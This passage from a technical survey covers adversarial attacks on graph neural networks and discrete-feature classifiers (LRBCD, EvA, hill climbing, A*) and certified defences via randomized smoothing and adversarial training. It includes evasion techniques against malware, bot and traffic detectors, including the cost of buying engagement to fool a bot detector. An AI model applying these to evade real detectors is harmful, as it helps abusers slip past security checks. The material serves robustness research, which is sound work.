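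LRBCD typically lets an attacker add or remove links at each node up to half the number it has, rounded down. In a citation graph, an attacker can add or remove up to three links for a paper with six. A paper with one link can't have any links changed, although changes to its neighbors can still affect it. Each added or removed link counts toward the limits of both papers it connects.

The projection is the difficult part. With only a total budget, the attacker subtracts the same $\mu$ everywhere, but there is no comparably simple way to find the closest allowed point under thousands of overlapping limits. LRBCD therefore uses a greedy approximation. It sorts the possible flips in the block by their current values and goes down the list, accepting each flip that would not exceed the total budget or either paper's limit. It chooses the final flips the same way, so it doesn't need random draws.

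LRBCD's local limits matter more as the budget grows. Gosch and colleagues attacked a GCN on Cora-ML that was 82.5% accurate on the clean graph. With a 10% budget, PRBCD lowered its accuracy to 57.4% and LRBCD to 59.2%. With a 25% budget, the results were 38.0% and 48.5%. A good part of PRBCD's success at large budgets therefore came from rewiring individual neighborhoods more than LRBCD allows.

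### Evolving sets of flips

EvA, the evolutionary attack by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, searches among real graphs from the start. Each candidate is a list of flips as long as the budget allows, and the attacker begins with 1,024 random lists. Every round consists of the following steps:

1. Apply each list to the graph, run the model, and record its accuracy. A lower accuracy makes a better candidate.
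2. Keep the best lists, and choose parents for new ones by repeatedly picking two lists at random and taking the better of the two.
3. Cut the parents at random points and join alternating pieces, a step called crossover. With a single cut, the new list takes its first flips from one parent and the rest from the other.
4. Replace each flip in the new lists with a different one with a probability of 1%. This step is called mutation.

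After 500 rounds, the attacker uses the best list. Crossover keeps groups of flips together, so two flips that only work together can spread through the population. The attack doesn't need gradients, fractional links or any knowledge of the model's weights.

Most links are too far from the attacked nodes to matter, so picking links uniformly during mutation would waste many flips. EvA instead requires at least one end of each new link to be an attacked node that the model still classifies correctly. The other end can be any node, even one the model already misclassifies, because it may still help cause its neighbor to be misclassified. At a 10% budget on Cora-ML, this targeted mutation lowered a GCN's accuracy to 42.0%, compared with 48.3% for uniform mutation.

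The attack uses little memory because the attacker stores only the flips. Memory use grows in proportion to the budget and the number of candidates rather than the square of the number of nodes. With a budget of 76 flips, 1,024 candidate lists contain about 78,000 numbers, while a single full adjacency matrix for Cora-ML has almost 7.9 million.

The table shows a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML under each attack. Its accuracy on the clean graph was 81.1%. Each budget is a share of the links that touch the attacked nodes, and the versions with a per-node limit let each node's number of links grow by at most half.

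| Attack | 2% budget | 5% budget | 10% budget | 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRBCD | 73.2% | 66.5% | 58.5% | 47.2% |
| EvA | 69.0% | 53.0% | 42.0% | 35.4% |
| LRBCD (limit for each node) | 75.9% | 71.1% | 64.4% | 57.4% |
| EvA (limit for each node) | 69.8% | 60.2% | 56.1% | 52.9% |

The test set contains about 281 papers with roughly 1,500 links, so a 5% budget allows about 76 flips. EvA made the GCN misclassify about 79 additional papers, roughly one per flip, while PRBCD made it misclassify about 41. At budgets of up to 10%, EvA reduced accuracy more with a limit on flips per node than PRBCD did without one.

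The two attacks also targeted different papers. Both used most of their budget on papers with few links, which are easier to get misclassified. EvA used more of its budget than PRBCD did on well-connected papers and on papers that the GCN had classified with a wide margin. It seems to have found combinations of changes that work against apparently difficult targets.

When attacking a single node, the search uses the tanh margin instead of accuracy, because accuracy stays at 1 until the attack succeeds. With this margin, the search outperformed PRBCD whenever the attacker could make more than one flip.

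EvA was slightly or clearly weaker than other attacks in some tests. On PubMed, with a limit for each node and a 15% budget, LRBCD lowered a GCN's accuracy to 56.8%, while EvA lowered it to 61.0%. On Ogbn-Arxiv, a citation network with about 169,000 papers, a 1% budget let PRBCD lower accuracy to 66.3%, slightly below the 66.9% reached by the basic version of EvA. Larger graphs have so many possible flips that EvA's 1,024 lists cover very little of the search space.

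Akhondzadeh and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the target papers into groups and attacking each group in turn with a share of the budget. On Ogbn-Arxiv, this lowered accuracy from 66.9% to 61.1% at the 1% budget. Splitting the targets also made PRBCD much stronger, although EvA was still more effective. Comparing EvA with splitting to PRBCD without it would therefore exaggerate the benefit of evolutionary search.

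EvA's main drawback is that it has to run the model many times. With 1,024 candidates and 500 rounds, it needs about 512,000 runs, whereas PRBCD needs about 600, each with a gradient computation. Akhondzadeh and colleagues save time by joining many changed graphs into one large graph and processing it on a powerful GPU. On PubMed, the two attacks performed about equally well when each had less than a minute, and EvA did better with more time. An outsider querying someone else's system could hardly send half a million queries unnoticed.

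### Attacks on binary features

Feature vectors are easier to attack than graphs in one respect, because changing one app or email doesn't affect the predictions for others. But malware still has to run after the changes.

The usual solution is to list the changes that preserve the program's behavior and search only among those. An attacker limited to additions, for example, can repeatedly add the feature that lowers the detector's score the most. Grosse and colleagues attacked Android malware detectors this way, using gradients to rank the features. Kulynych and colleagues describe other attacks that don't need access to the detector's weights. Some try allowed changes and keep the best one, and others use an evolutionary search.

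Kulynych and colleagues tested an attack that closely resembles malware padding. An eavesdropper can often tell which website someone is visiting from the sequence of encrypted packets. To mislead the eavesdropper's classifier, the user can add dummy packets but can't remove real ones without breaking the page. The classifier they tested was 97.8% accurate. They used hill climbing, which tries every allowed insertion and makes the best one, to change 577 recordings averaging 1,750 packets each. It fooled the classifier every time, adding an average of only 12 dummy packets.

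In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021), Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several of the best partial attacks at each step instead of one. One target was a spam filter whose input is a binary vector that records only which words an email contains. Replacing about 10% of the words with others of similar meaning cut the filter's accuracy from 97.1% to 15.1%. Random changes had no such effect. Replacing a word usually means one deletion and one addition in the vector, so an attacker limited to additions couldn't make these changes.

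A clear example of an attack that preserves function comes from genetics. Different three-letter sequences of DNA can code for the same building block of a protein, so an attacker can change the letters without changing the protein. Changing about 10% of the letters in this way reduced a gene classifier's accuracy from 94.6% to 8.9%. The task was somewhat artificial, because the examples of non-genes were real gene segments with half of their letters randomly altered. Still, the attack shows how badly a classifier can fail on inputs that encode the same protein.

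### Finding the cheapest possible attack

For some classifiers, an attacker can prove that they have found the easiest attack. Kulynych and colleagues build a graph whose nodes are the allowed versions of an input. An edge joins two versions when one change turns one into the other, and its weight measures how hard that change is to make. The attacker then searches for the path with the lowest total weight from the original input to any misclassified version.

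They solve it with A*, a standard search algorithm. For each version $x$ it has reached, A* adds the cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost, then continues from the version with the lowest total. If the estimate is never too high, no misclassified version has a lower cost than the first one A* selects.

A linear detector has a simple estimate of this kind. If the attacker pays for the total amount of change across all features, the remaining cost is at least

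$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\max_i |w_i|}$$

where $f(x)$ is the distance between the detector's score and its threshold, and $w_i$ are the feature weights. A score that is 3 above the threshold can't drop below it with less than 3 units of change if no weight is larger than 1. The estimate allows fractional changes, which real attackers can't make, so it can be too low but never too high.

Kulynych and colleagues tested this on a linear detector of automated Twitter accounts with an accuracy of 88%. For the 41 test accounts that it flagged, the smallest successful attack changed 2.2 features on average. This result is both an attack and a certificate, since no smaller number of the allowed changes would have fooled the detector. They also computed how robust the detector would appear if features could change by fractions. The minimum change actually needed was up to 26 times higher, so the relaxation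 made attacks on this detector look much easier than they were.

Hill climbing found an attack with an equally low cost for every account and used much less computation, but it didn't prove that the cost was minimal. This isn't surprising for a linear model, where the effects of different features add up. Neural networks are harder because a safe estimate of the remaining cost takes a lot of computation, and a quick approximation can be too high, which removes the guarantee.

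In another test, the costs were actual prices, and the attacker could only buy extra tweets, replies, likes and retweets from online services. A successful attack existed for 70% of the accounts, at an average cost of at least $35.70.

### How far the criticism of PGD holds

The criticism was largely right about PGD in its original form, which has no way to turn fractional links into a graph, but it was too pessimistic about adapted versions. Using probabilities, repeated sampling and a better loss made gradient attacks the strongest available for several years. Akhondzadeh and colleagues still treated PRBCD and LRBCD as the attacks to beat when they published EvA in 2025.

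Avoiding gradients does not by itself make an attack strong. Hanjun Dai and colleagues tried an evolutionary search on graphs in 2018, but gradient attacks soon surpassed it. Akhondzadeh and colleagues attribute the search's weakness to the choice of loss and mutation. In their tests at a 10% budget, a basic evolutionary search guided by cross-entropy reduced a GCN's accuracy to 76.9%, while the gradient attack PRBCD reduced it to 58.5%.

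The gap between 58.5% and EvA's 42.0% shows that gradient attacks were far from optimal on this model. EvA may also be far from optimal, since it kept improving when Akhondzadeh and colleagues gave it more candidates or more rounds, and it has no proof like A*'s. They suggest combining gradients with evolutionary search next. PRBCD still needs far less compute per attack, which matters most in adversarial training, where the attack has to run again after every model update.

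## How is a prediction on discrete data certified?

Certifying a smoothed classifier's prediction means proving that no allowed attack can change the majority choice. Suppose the classifier labels a Cora-ML paper "neural networks" because the base classifier chose that subject for 90% of random variations of the paper's words. An attacker who deletes one word changes the probabilities of the variations, which can lower the 90%. The certificate is a calculation of the largest possible drop. If the share stays above one half even after that drop, deleting any single word cannot change the label.

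### The worst classifier with the same votes

Let $p$ be the vote share, meaning the probability that the base classifier gives a random variation of the input $x$ the winning class $y$. The calculation uses no other information about the base classifier. Many different classifiers have the same vote share on $x$, and some of them would do much worse than others on an attacked input $\tilde{x}$. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, therefore calculate the result for the worst of them:

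$$\rho = \min_{h}\ \Pr\big(h(\phi(\tilde{x})) = y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big(h(\phi(x)) = y\big) = p$$

Here $h$ can be any classifier and $\phi$ is the random noise. The real base classifier is one of the candidates, so its vote share on $\tilde{x}$ is at least $\rho$. If $\rho$ is above 0.5 for every $\tilde{x}$ in the perturbation set, the prediction is certified.

There are too many classifiers to try them all, but a greedy rule finds the minimum exactly. The likelihood ratio of a variation $z$ is the probability of getting $z$ from $x$ divided by the probability of getting it from $\tilde{x}$. The worst classifier assigns class $y$ to variations in order of decreasing ratio, starting with those that are common around $x$ but rare around $\tilde{x}$, until their probabilities under $x$ add up to the vote share $p$. It assigns all the others a different class. The same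 rule appears in statistics as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the best test for telling two distributions apart.

For example, let $p_+ = 0.01$ and $p_- = 0.6$, and suppose the attacker deletes the word "kernel". The noise keeps this word in 40% of the variations of the original paper. After the attack, the noise adds the word back in only 1% of variations. Variations with the word have a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.01, or 40, and those without it have a ratio of 0.6/0.99, or about 0.61.

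The worst classifier therefore starts with the variations that contain "kernel". They account for 0.4 of the original vote share but only 0.01 of the share after the attack. The remaining $p - 0.4$ comes from variations without the word, which are 0.99/0.6 = 1.65 times as common after the attack:

$$\rho = 0.01 + 1.65\,(p - 0.4)$$

This is above 0.5 when $p$ is above 0.697. A paper with a vote share of 90% keeps at least 83.5% and is safe.

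If the attack instead adds a word, that word is absent from 99% of the variations of the original paper and from 60% of the variations of the attacked paper. The worst classifier now starts with the variations that lack the word, which gives $\rho = (0.6/0.99)\,p$ for any $p$ up to 0.99, so the vote share must exceed 0.825.

### Several changes at once

The noise flips each entry independently, so the likelihood ratio is a product with one factor per entry. The factor is 1 wherever $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ agree, so only the $r_a + r_d$ entries that the attacker changed affect the result, even if the input has millions of entries. Their positions don't matter, so a single calculation covers all attacks with the same number of additions and deletions. Smaller attacks can't lower $\rho$ further, so only attacks that use the whole budget need to be checked.

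Suppose the attacker deletes one word and adds another. The noise can affect these two entries in four ways. If it leaves both as they were in $x$, the likelihood ratio is 66. If it flips both, the ratio is 1/66, and if it flips either one alone, the ratio is 1. The four outcomes therefore form three groups, and the greedy rule gives a threshold of 0.890.

Bojchevski and colleagues proved that this grouping always works. If $q$ is the number of changed entries that the noise flips in $x$, every variation with the same $q$ has the likelihood ratio

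$$\eta_q = \left(\frac{1-p_-}{p_+}\right)^{r_d}\left(\frac{1-p_+}{p_-}\right)^{r_a}\left(\frac{p_+\,p_-}{(1-p_+)(1-p_-)}\right)^{q}$$

There are only $r_a + r_d + 1$ groups, one for each value of $q$ from 0 to $r_a + r_d$. When $p_+ + p_-$ is below 1, the ratio falls as $q$ rises, so the groups are already in the right order for the greedy rule.

The table gives the vote share that a prediction must exceed. The last column is for noise that flips each entry with probability 0.1, so additions and deletions have the same threshold.

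| Number of changes | Deletions ($p_+ = 0.01$, $p_- = 0.6$) | Additions ($p_+ = 0.01$, $p_- = 0.6$) | Any flips (uniform rate of 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.697 | 0.825 | 0.944 |
| 2 | 0.816 | 0.986 | 0.994 |
| 3 | 0.889 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.959 | 0.999 | 0.99999 |

### Two flip probabilities for sparse data

Lee and colleagues used the same flip rate for every entry. This worked well for black-and-white images of handwritten digits, where it certified an average of 3.5 pixel flips, compared with 2.4 for a model smoothed with Gaussian noise. But a uniform rate works poorly for sparse data, because almost every entry is 0 and so most of the flips change a 0 to a 1.

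Bojchevski and colleagues calculated that a uniform flip rate of 0.01 would add about 28 random links per paper on Cora-ML. The average paper has about six real links, so a GNN would mostly average over unrelated papers. A lower rate would distort the graph less, but rates close to 0 give almost no certified robustness.

Bojchevski and colleagues solved this by giving additions and deletions separate rates, the $p_+$ and $p_-$ used above. One of their experiments used $p_+ = 0.00002$ and $p_- = 0.4$ for links. On Cora-ML, these rates add about 80 random links to the whole graph and delete about 3,200 of the real ones.

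The benefit was measured by certifying a GCN's predictions against changes to word features. The table shows the average, over all nodes, of each node's largest certified radius. Each column allows only one type of change.

| Noise | Deletions | Additions |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform rate of 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| $p_+ = 0.01$, $p_- = 0.6$ | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| $p_+ = 0.01$, $p_- = 0.8$ | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| $p_+ = 0$, $p_- = 0.8$ | 18.66 | 2.14 |

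The uniform rate was 0.1 because higher rates reduced accuracy too much. Even at this rate, an abstract with 50 words would gain about 280 random words. An older method that hides most of the entries instead of flipping them did no better, with an average of 2.01.

Heavy noise on the words has little effect on accuracy. In a comparison of several noise levels, accuracy differed by at most 2%, and noise sometimes improved it, probably because training on noisy inputs reduces overfitting. The base classifier must be trained on such noise, or its votes would be too inconsistent to certify much. Noise on the links, however, reduced accuracy.

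### Why additions are harder to certify

Bojchevski and colleagues found that added edges were the hardest changes to certify. They attribute this to most papers having few links, which lets an attacker easily change a paper's label by linking it to a few papers on another subject. This is plausible, given how well the attacks on GNNs work, but the thresholds point to another reason, unrelated to how vulnerable the GNN is.

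For deletions, consider the votes against the winning class. In the worst case, they all come from variations in which the deleted words are missing. With $p_+ = 0.01$ and $p_- = 0.6$, each deletion makes these variations 1.65 times as common, so five deletions multiply the opposing votes by about 12. The prediction is safe if they make up less than 1/24 of the total at the start. As a formula, the vote share must satisfy

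$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{p_-}{1-p_+}\right)^{r_d}$$

as long as $(1-p_+)^{r_d}$ is at least one half, which holds here for up to 68 deletions.

Additions are harder to certify than deletions because the noise rarely produces the added entry by itself. With the link rates $p_+ = 0.00002$ and $p_- = 0.4$, a link that an attacker adds appears in only one in 50,000 variations of the original graph but in 60% of variations of the attacked graph, which makes such variations 30,000 times as common. The original votes therefore contain almost no information about how the GNN behaves when the link is present. To rule out a changed label, the vote share must exceed 0.99998, compared with 0.8 for one deleted link.

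A low certified ratio for added edges therefore doesn't prove that the GNN is easy to attack. The classifier may be fragile, or the noise may add too few edges to certify even a robust classifier.

Noise that only deletes entries limits how many additions can be certified, even with a unanimous vote. With $p_+ = 0$ and $p_- = 0.8$, a variation loses all $r_a$ entries the attacker added with probability $0.8^{r_a}$, which is 41% for four additions. The other 59% of variations contain an entry that never occurs in variations of the original input, so four additions can't be certified. This is why deletion-only noise has a low radius for additions in the table above, even though it has the highest radius for deletions.

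This is a serious drawback for malware detection, where attackers mostly add features. Bojchevski and colleagues suggest that a certificate for deletions can help against added edges if the attacker added them before the defender saw the graph. The clean graph is then a few deletions away, and a certificate that covers those deletions proves that the prediction is the same on the clean graph.

The results also depend on the type of GNN. GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbor, was more robust than a GCN to changed words but less robust to changed links. APPNP, which makes predictions from the words alone and then spreads them through the graph, was the most robust to changed links. Still, Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the models was really robust, especially to changes in the graph.

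They also certified labels for whole graphs, using a dataset of 188 chemical compounds. Because molecules are small, this test could use much heavier noise ($p_+ = 0.2$ and $p_- = 0.4$), and a high share of the predictions could be certified for both additions and deletions.

### From four days to milliseconds

Grouping the variations well also saves a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues sorted them by the number of flips needed to reach them from $x$ and from $\tilde{x}$, counted over the whole input. This gives up to $(d+1)^2$ groups for $d$ entries, though small radii require far fewer. For the links in Cora-ML, the upper limit is over 15 trillion. Counting flips only among the entries where $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ differ leaves six groups for a budget of five flips.

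On ImageNet photographs, the older calculation took about four days for each noise level and radius. The newer one took 2.5 milliseconds and gave identical results. With a flip rate of 0.8, both certified 54% of the images as correctly classified and stable for one changed value, and 18% for seven. A 2020 method with a looser bound took 28 milliseconds and certified 36% for one changed value and 0% for seven.

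The saving is smaller in practice than these times suggest. The four-day calculation only has to run once, because Lee and colleagues could reuse its result for any model and any image of the same size. Both times also exclude the sampling of votes, which takes equally long with either method. The improvement matters most for graphs, which can have far more entries than an image and vary in size, so there is often no earlier result to reuse.

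Fast calculation also makes it practical to certify changes to links and words together, with separate flip rates and budgets for each. The number of groups is then the number for links multiplied by the number for words. Bojchevski and colleagues found that these joint certificates were slightly weaker than those for one type of change.

### Why a million random variations?

The thresholds apply to the true vote share, but calculating it for one paper would mean classifying all $2^{2879}$ possible variations of its words. Bojchevski and colleagues instead draw 1,000 variations to find which class gets the most votes, then draw a million new ones to estimate that class's share. They use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method, to convert the vote count into a lower limit for the true share. At 99% confidence, this limit exceeds the true share in at most 1% of cases.

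If all $n$ sampled votes agree, the lower limit is $0.01^{1/n}$, which is 0.9954 for 1,000 votes and 0.999995 for a million. With $p_+ = 0.01$ and $p_- = 0.6$, 1,000 votes can certify at most nine deletions, and a million can certify 23. Each tenfold increase in votes adds only four or five deletions. A million votes are barely enough to certify one added link at the rates discussed above, since at most seven of them may go to other classes.

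Sampling takes most of the running time. Certifying all the test nodes in Cora-ML took less than 25 minutes, or about half a second per node, partly because a single run of the GNN produces a vote for every node.

The 99% confidence level applies to each prediction separately. Among 1,000 certified papers, up to ten on average could have an overestimated vote share. Some of those certificates would still be correct, because the real base classifier is rarely as bad as the worst case the certificate assumes.

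With more than two classes, a class can win with less than half of the votes. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore also compare a lower limit on the winning class's share with an upper limit on the runner-up's. These limits must be more cautious because several have to hold at the same time. On average, the comparison increased the certified ratio by only about 0.012.

A certificate should account for every vote, including those discarded. *AuditVotes* discards votes in which the base classifier has low confidence. If only a tenth of the votes remain, a class with 90% of them has only 9% of all votes. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) showed, for Gaussian noise on images, that using a class's share of the remaining votes in the ordinary formula can produce false certificates.

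### How much robustness the certificate misses

Lee and colleagues call their certificate "tight", meaning that no better bound is possible from the vote share alone. Some classifier with this vote share falls to $\rho$ on the attacked input, but the classifier in use may be much more robust.

They measured the gap on the black-and-white digit images by checking every possible attack with one or two pixel flips. The certificate guaranteed an accuracy of 92.1% for one flip, compared with an exact figure of 95.4%. For two flips, it guaranteed 77.4%, compared with 92.6%. Most of the predictions that the certificate left undecided at two flips were therefore robust. An exhaustive check is possible here because a digit has only about 307,000 pairs of pixels, whereas Cora-ML has trillions of pairs of possible links.

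Knowing more about the classifier can close the gap between the general bound and the true worst case. Lee and colleagues also smoothed a decision tree that uses each feature at most once, and calculated the exact worst case by working through its branches. Each input was a list of 1,024 yes-or-no features describing the parts of a molecule. With one feature flipped, the exact minimum probability was on average 0.36 higher than the general bound. This method doesn't extend to neural networks, where the effects of different features are much harder to separate.

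On graphs, certifying each paper separately also misses some robustness, because it lets the attacker change a different set of edges for each paper. A real attacker has to fool all of them with a single changed graph. Neighboring papers also tend to have the same subject, which Bojchevski and colleagues suggest a better certificate could use.

### Adding noise to only some nodes

An attacker on a social network may control a few accounts completely but have no access to the others. The ordinary certificate is poorly suited to this threat because its calculation is the same whether 40 deleted words all come from one paper or from 40 different papers. With $p_+ = 0.01$ and $p_- = 0.6$, certifying those 40 deletions would require a vote share above 0.999999999, which a million samples can't establish.

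*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that the features belong to nodes. Its noise first selects each node with probability $s$, then flips features only in the selected nodes. The classifier also receives a list of the selected nodes.

If the attacker controls $r$ nodes, the noise selects all of them with a probability of $s^r$. In every other case, at least one attacked node is visible without noise, and the certificate assumes that all these votes are lost. For the cases in which all attacked nodes are selected, the usual calculation for flipped features applies. The vote share for this calculation is

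$$p' = \frac{p - (1 - s^r)}{s^r}$$

and the resulting bound, multiplied by $s^r$, must exceed 0.5.

With $s = 0.81$, one of the best values on Cora-ML, $s^r$ is 0.53 for three nodes and 0.43 for four, so the method cannot certify a prediction against an attacker who controls more than three nodes. Small attacks are also harder to certify against at the same flip rates. For example, certifying against one deleted word requires a vote share of 0.812 instead of 0.697. In return, about a fifth of the nodes stay free of noise in each variation, so the flip rates for the others can be much higher.

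Scholten and colleagues tested an attacker who can delete up to 40 words from one paper, which is most of an average abstract. Ordinary flip noise gave higher accuracy but weaker certificates, and hiding all the features of the selected nodes had the opposite effect. Their method combined accuracy and certified accuracy better than either. They implemented it only for node features, although they expect it to work for edges.

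### Voting over fixed groups of edges

GNNCert and AGNNCert certify predictions on graphs without random noise. They split the edges into a fixed number of groups, using a rule that depends only on the two nodes an edge connects. The base classifier then makes one prediction from each group, and the most common one becomes the final prediction.

Each edge belongs to exactly one group, so adding or deleting an edge can change only one vote. Suppose there are 30 groups and the winning class leads by 24 votes to 6. Eight changed edges can at worst bring the vote to 16 to 14, and a ninth can produce a tie, so the prediction is certified for up to eight changes.

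This guarantee is certain rather than 99% likely, and it takes 30 runs of the model instead of a million. It also treats additions and deletions alike, which is a major advantage over sparse noise. But each prediction uses only a small part of the graph. With 30 groups, Cora-ML would have about 266 links per group for 2,810 papers, so the classifier would have to rely almost entirely on the papers' words. With five groups, each would have more links, but even a unanimous vote could certify only two changes.

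### Deleting words from a sequence

Counting flips works badly for ordinary text, where word order matters. Inserting one word at the beginning moves every later word by one position, so a comparison by position would show changes almost everywhere. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another, so it counts this insertion as a single change.

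Noise that randomly deletes words can certify all three types of edit. Suppose it deletes 90% of the words, and the attacker replaces one. The replaced word is missing from 90% of the variations, so the attack does not change those variations. At most 10% of the votes can change, so a vote share above 60% is enough to certify the prediction.

The best deletion rate depends on the length of the text, because a long review can lose a larger share of its words than a short one and still be understandable. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) increases the rate with length so that about the same number of words remains. For example, keeping 20 words on average means deleting 90% of a 200-word text but 95% of a 400-word text. An attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the rate, which makes the proof harder. The paper's bound is valid but may not be the best possible.

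Huang and colleagues tested four tasks, including spam detection and the classification of reviews. The average certified radius was more than 50% larger than with earlier methods, while accuracy fell by no more than 2%. Most of the gain was on long texts. They acknowledge that edit distance is only a rough measure of meaning. For example, inserting "not" is a single edit but can reverse the meaning of a review, so a certificate that covers it may guarantee the wrong answer.

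### Combining discrete and continuous changes

Some inputs, such as a picture with a caption, have both discrete and continuous parts. A separate certificate for each part holds only if the other part stays the same. An attacker who changes both can therefore change the prediction while staying within each certificate's limit.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a certificate that covers discrete and continuous changes at once. It uses the same greedy rule, but ranks the variations by the product of the discrete and continuous likelihood ratios. Flip noise alone produces a few large groups of variations with equal ratios, and the worst-case classifier usually has to split one of them. Gaussian noise on the continuous part spreads the ratios out, so a single cutoff is enough.

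In a test on census data, the model predicted income from numbers and categories. When an attacker could change only the numbers, over 30% of people had predictions that were correct and certified as stable for changes of size 1.9. When the attacker could also change two categories, no prediction was certified for numerical changes larger than 0.75.

Delattre and colleagues also tested a safety filter on pairs of pictures and texts that are harmless separately but hateful together. When the attacker could only add words at the end, the joint certificate covered an average of 3.07 added tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 3.26 for a certificate that covers only the text. These figures come from a very cautious filter, which blocks a pair if more than about one in 22,000 random variations looks unsafe. This makes a decision to block easy to certify but could lead to many false alarms.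 When the attacker could change any token, the averages fell to 0.33 for the joint certificate and 1.02 for text alone. Changing one or two words is often enough to make an unsafe text harmless, so a large certified radius would sometimes be wrong.

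## How does adversarial training affect certified robustness for continuous inputs?

Adversarial training can make a model's predictions much easier to certify, although it doesn't prove robustness by itself. In 2019, it raised the certified accuracy of smoothed image classifiers by up to 16 percentage points. It barely helps on its own with certificates that bound a network's outputs directly, but it is useful as part of other training methods.

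### The Gaussian certificate

Smoothed image classifiers usually use Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Suppose the base classifier gives the winning class on a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies and the runner-up on a share $p_B$. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same under every change with a Euclidean length below

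$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for a probability of 50%, about 1 for 84% and about 2 for 98%. The table gives the radius for $\sigma = 0.5$ with two classes, so $p_B = 1 - p_A$.

| Vote share of the winning class | 60% | 80% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
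| Certified radius | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 1.16 | 1.55 |

Raising the vote share from 80% to 99% doesn't change the predicted class, but it almost triples the certified radius. Adversarial training increases the radius by raising the vote shares that go into the formula, without changing the formula itself.

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 3,072 color values between 0 and 1, so a radius of 0.5 lets an attacker change one value by 0.5 or all of them by about 0.009, which is roughly two of the 255 brightness steps.

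Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, derive the formula from a limit on how fast vote shares can change. Among all base classifiers with the same vote share, the share falls fastest for one that separates the classes with a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. Moving the image by a distance $r$ lowers $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ by exactly $r/\sigma$ for that classifier and by at most $r/\sigma$ for any other. The runner-up's value can likewise rise by at most $r/\sigma$, so the two values can't meet until $r$ reaches $R$.

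Many papers simplify the formula to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ by assuming that all the other votes go to one other class. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this version cannot certify any radius when $p_A$ is one half or less. If the winner has 45% of the votes and the runner-up only 10%, the full formula still gives a radius of 0.29 at $\sigma = 0.5$.

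At a fixed vote share, doubling $\sigma$ doubles the certified radius. But heavier noise also makes images harder to recognize, which lowers the vote share, so light noise works best for small radii and heavy noise for large ones. The number of noise samples also limits the radius. With 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about $3.8\sigma$.

### Attacking the averaged prediction

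As with discrete data, smoothing needs a base classifier trained on noisy inputs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy is far lower without this training. Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy copies of each image, and this noise-only training became the standard baseline.

Salman and colleagues added an attack, in a method they call SmoothAdv. Like accuracy, a majority vote changes only in jumps, so they attack a smooth substitute instead. Let $F(x)_y$ be the probability that the base network gives the correct class $y$. The attacker averages this probability over the noise $\delta$ and looks for the image within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original that makes the average as low as possible:

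$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_2 \le \epsilon}\Big(-\log \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[F(x'+\delta)_y\big]\Big)$$

Training estimates this average from a few noise samples. For each image, it goes as follows:

1. Draw between one and eight noise samples.
2. Add each sample to the image, run the network on these noisy copies, and average the probabilities of the correct class.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, take a step along it, and project back if the image has moved further than $\epsilon$. Return to step 2 with the same noise samples, for up to ten rounds in total.
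4. Add the same noise samples to the final image and update the network's weights on these copies, using the original label.

After training, certification works as before, with ordinary votes and fresh noise, so a weak attack during training might waste computation but can't make a certificate false.

### The log of an average or the average of logs

Cohen and colleagues had tried a similar attack that averages the losses of the noisy copies, $\mathbb{E}_{\delta}[-\log F(x'+\delta)_y]$, and found it ineffective. Averaging the losses can lead the attacker to a worse choice of $x'$.

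Suppose there are two classes and four noisy copies of an input. Change A leaves the network 90% sure of the correct class on three copies and 0.01% sure on the fourth, so only one copy votes for the wrong class. Change B leaves it 40% sure on all four, so every copy votes for the wrong class and the smoothed classifier gets the input wrong. An attacker who maximizes the average negative log probability of the correct class picks A, because A scores 2.4 and B scores 0.9. Averaging the probabilities before taking the negative log gives 0.4 for A and 0.9 for B, so the attacker correctly picks B.

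With a single noise sample, the average has only one term and the two formulas are identical. Salman and colleagues trained their models for ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, with one sample per image, so the choice of formula can't explain their gains on that dataset. On CIFAR-10, training with more samples tended to produce models with higher certified accuracy. In their attacks on finished models, SmoothAdv with one sample was weaker than plain PGD on the base classifier, but it kept improving up to about 128 samples.

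### Results on images

The table compares certified accuracy for noise-only training and SmoothAdv.

| Dataset | Radius | Noise-only training | SmoothAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 49% | 56% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 19% | 28% |
| ImageNet | 3.5 | 9% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 61% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 22% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.25 | 4% | 16% |

These figures somewhat overstate SmoothAdv's advantage. Each SmoothAdv figure is the best result at that radius from a large search over noise levels, attack strengths and numbers of samples, whereas the baseline figures come from the few models that Cohen and colleagues had published. The ImageNet test also used only 500 images, so the gain of seven points at radius 0.5 is about 35 images.

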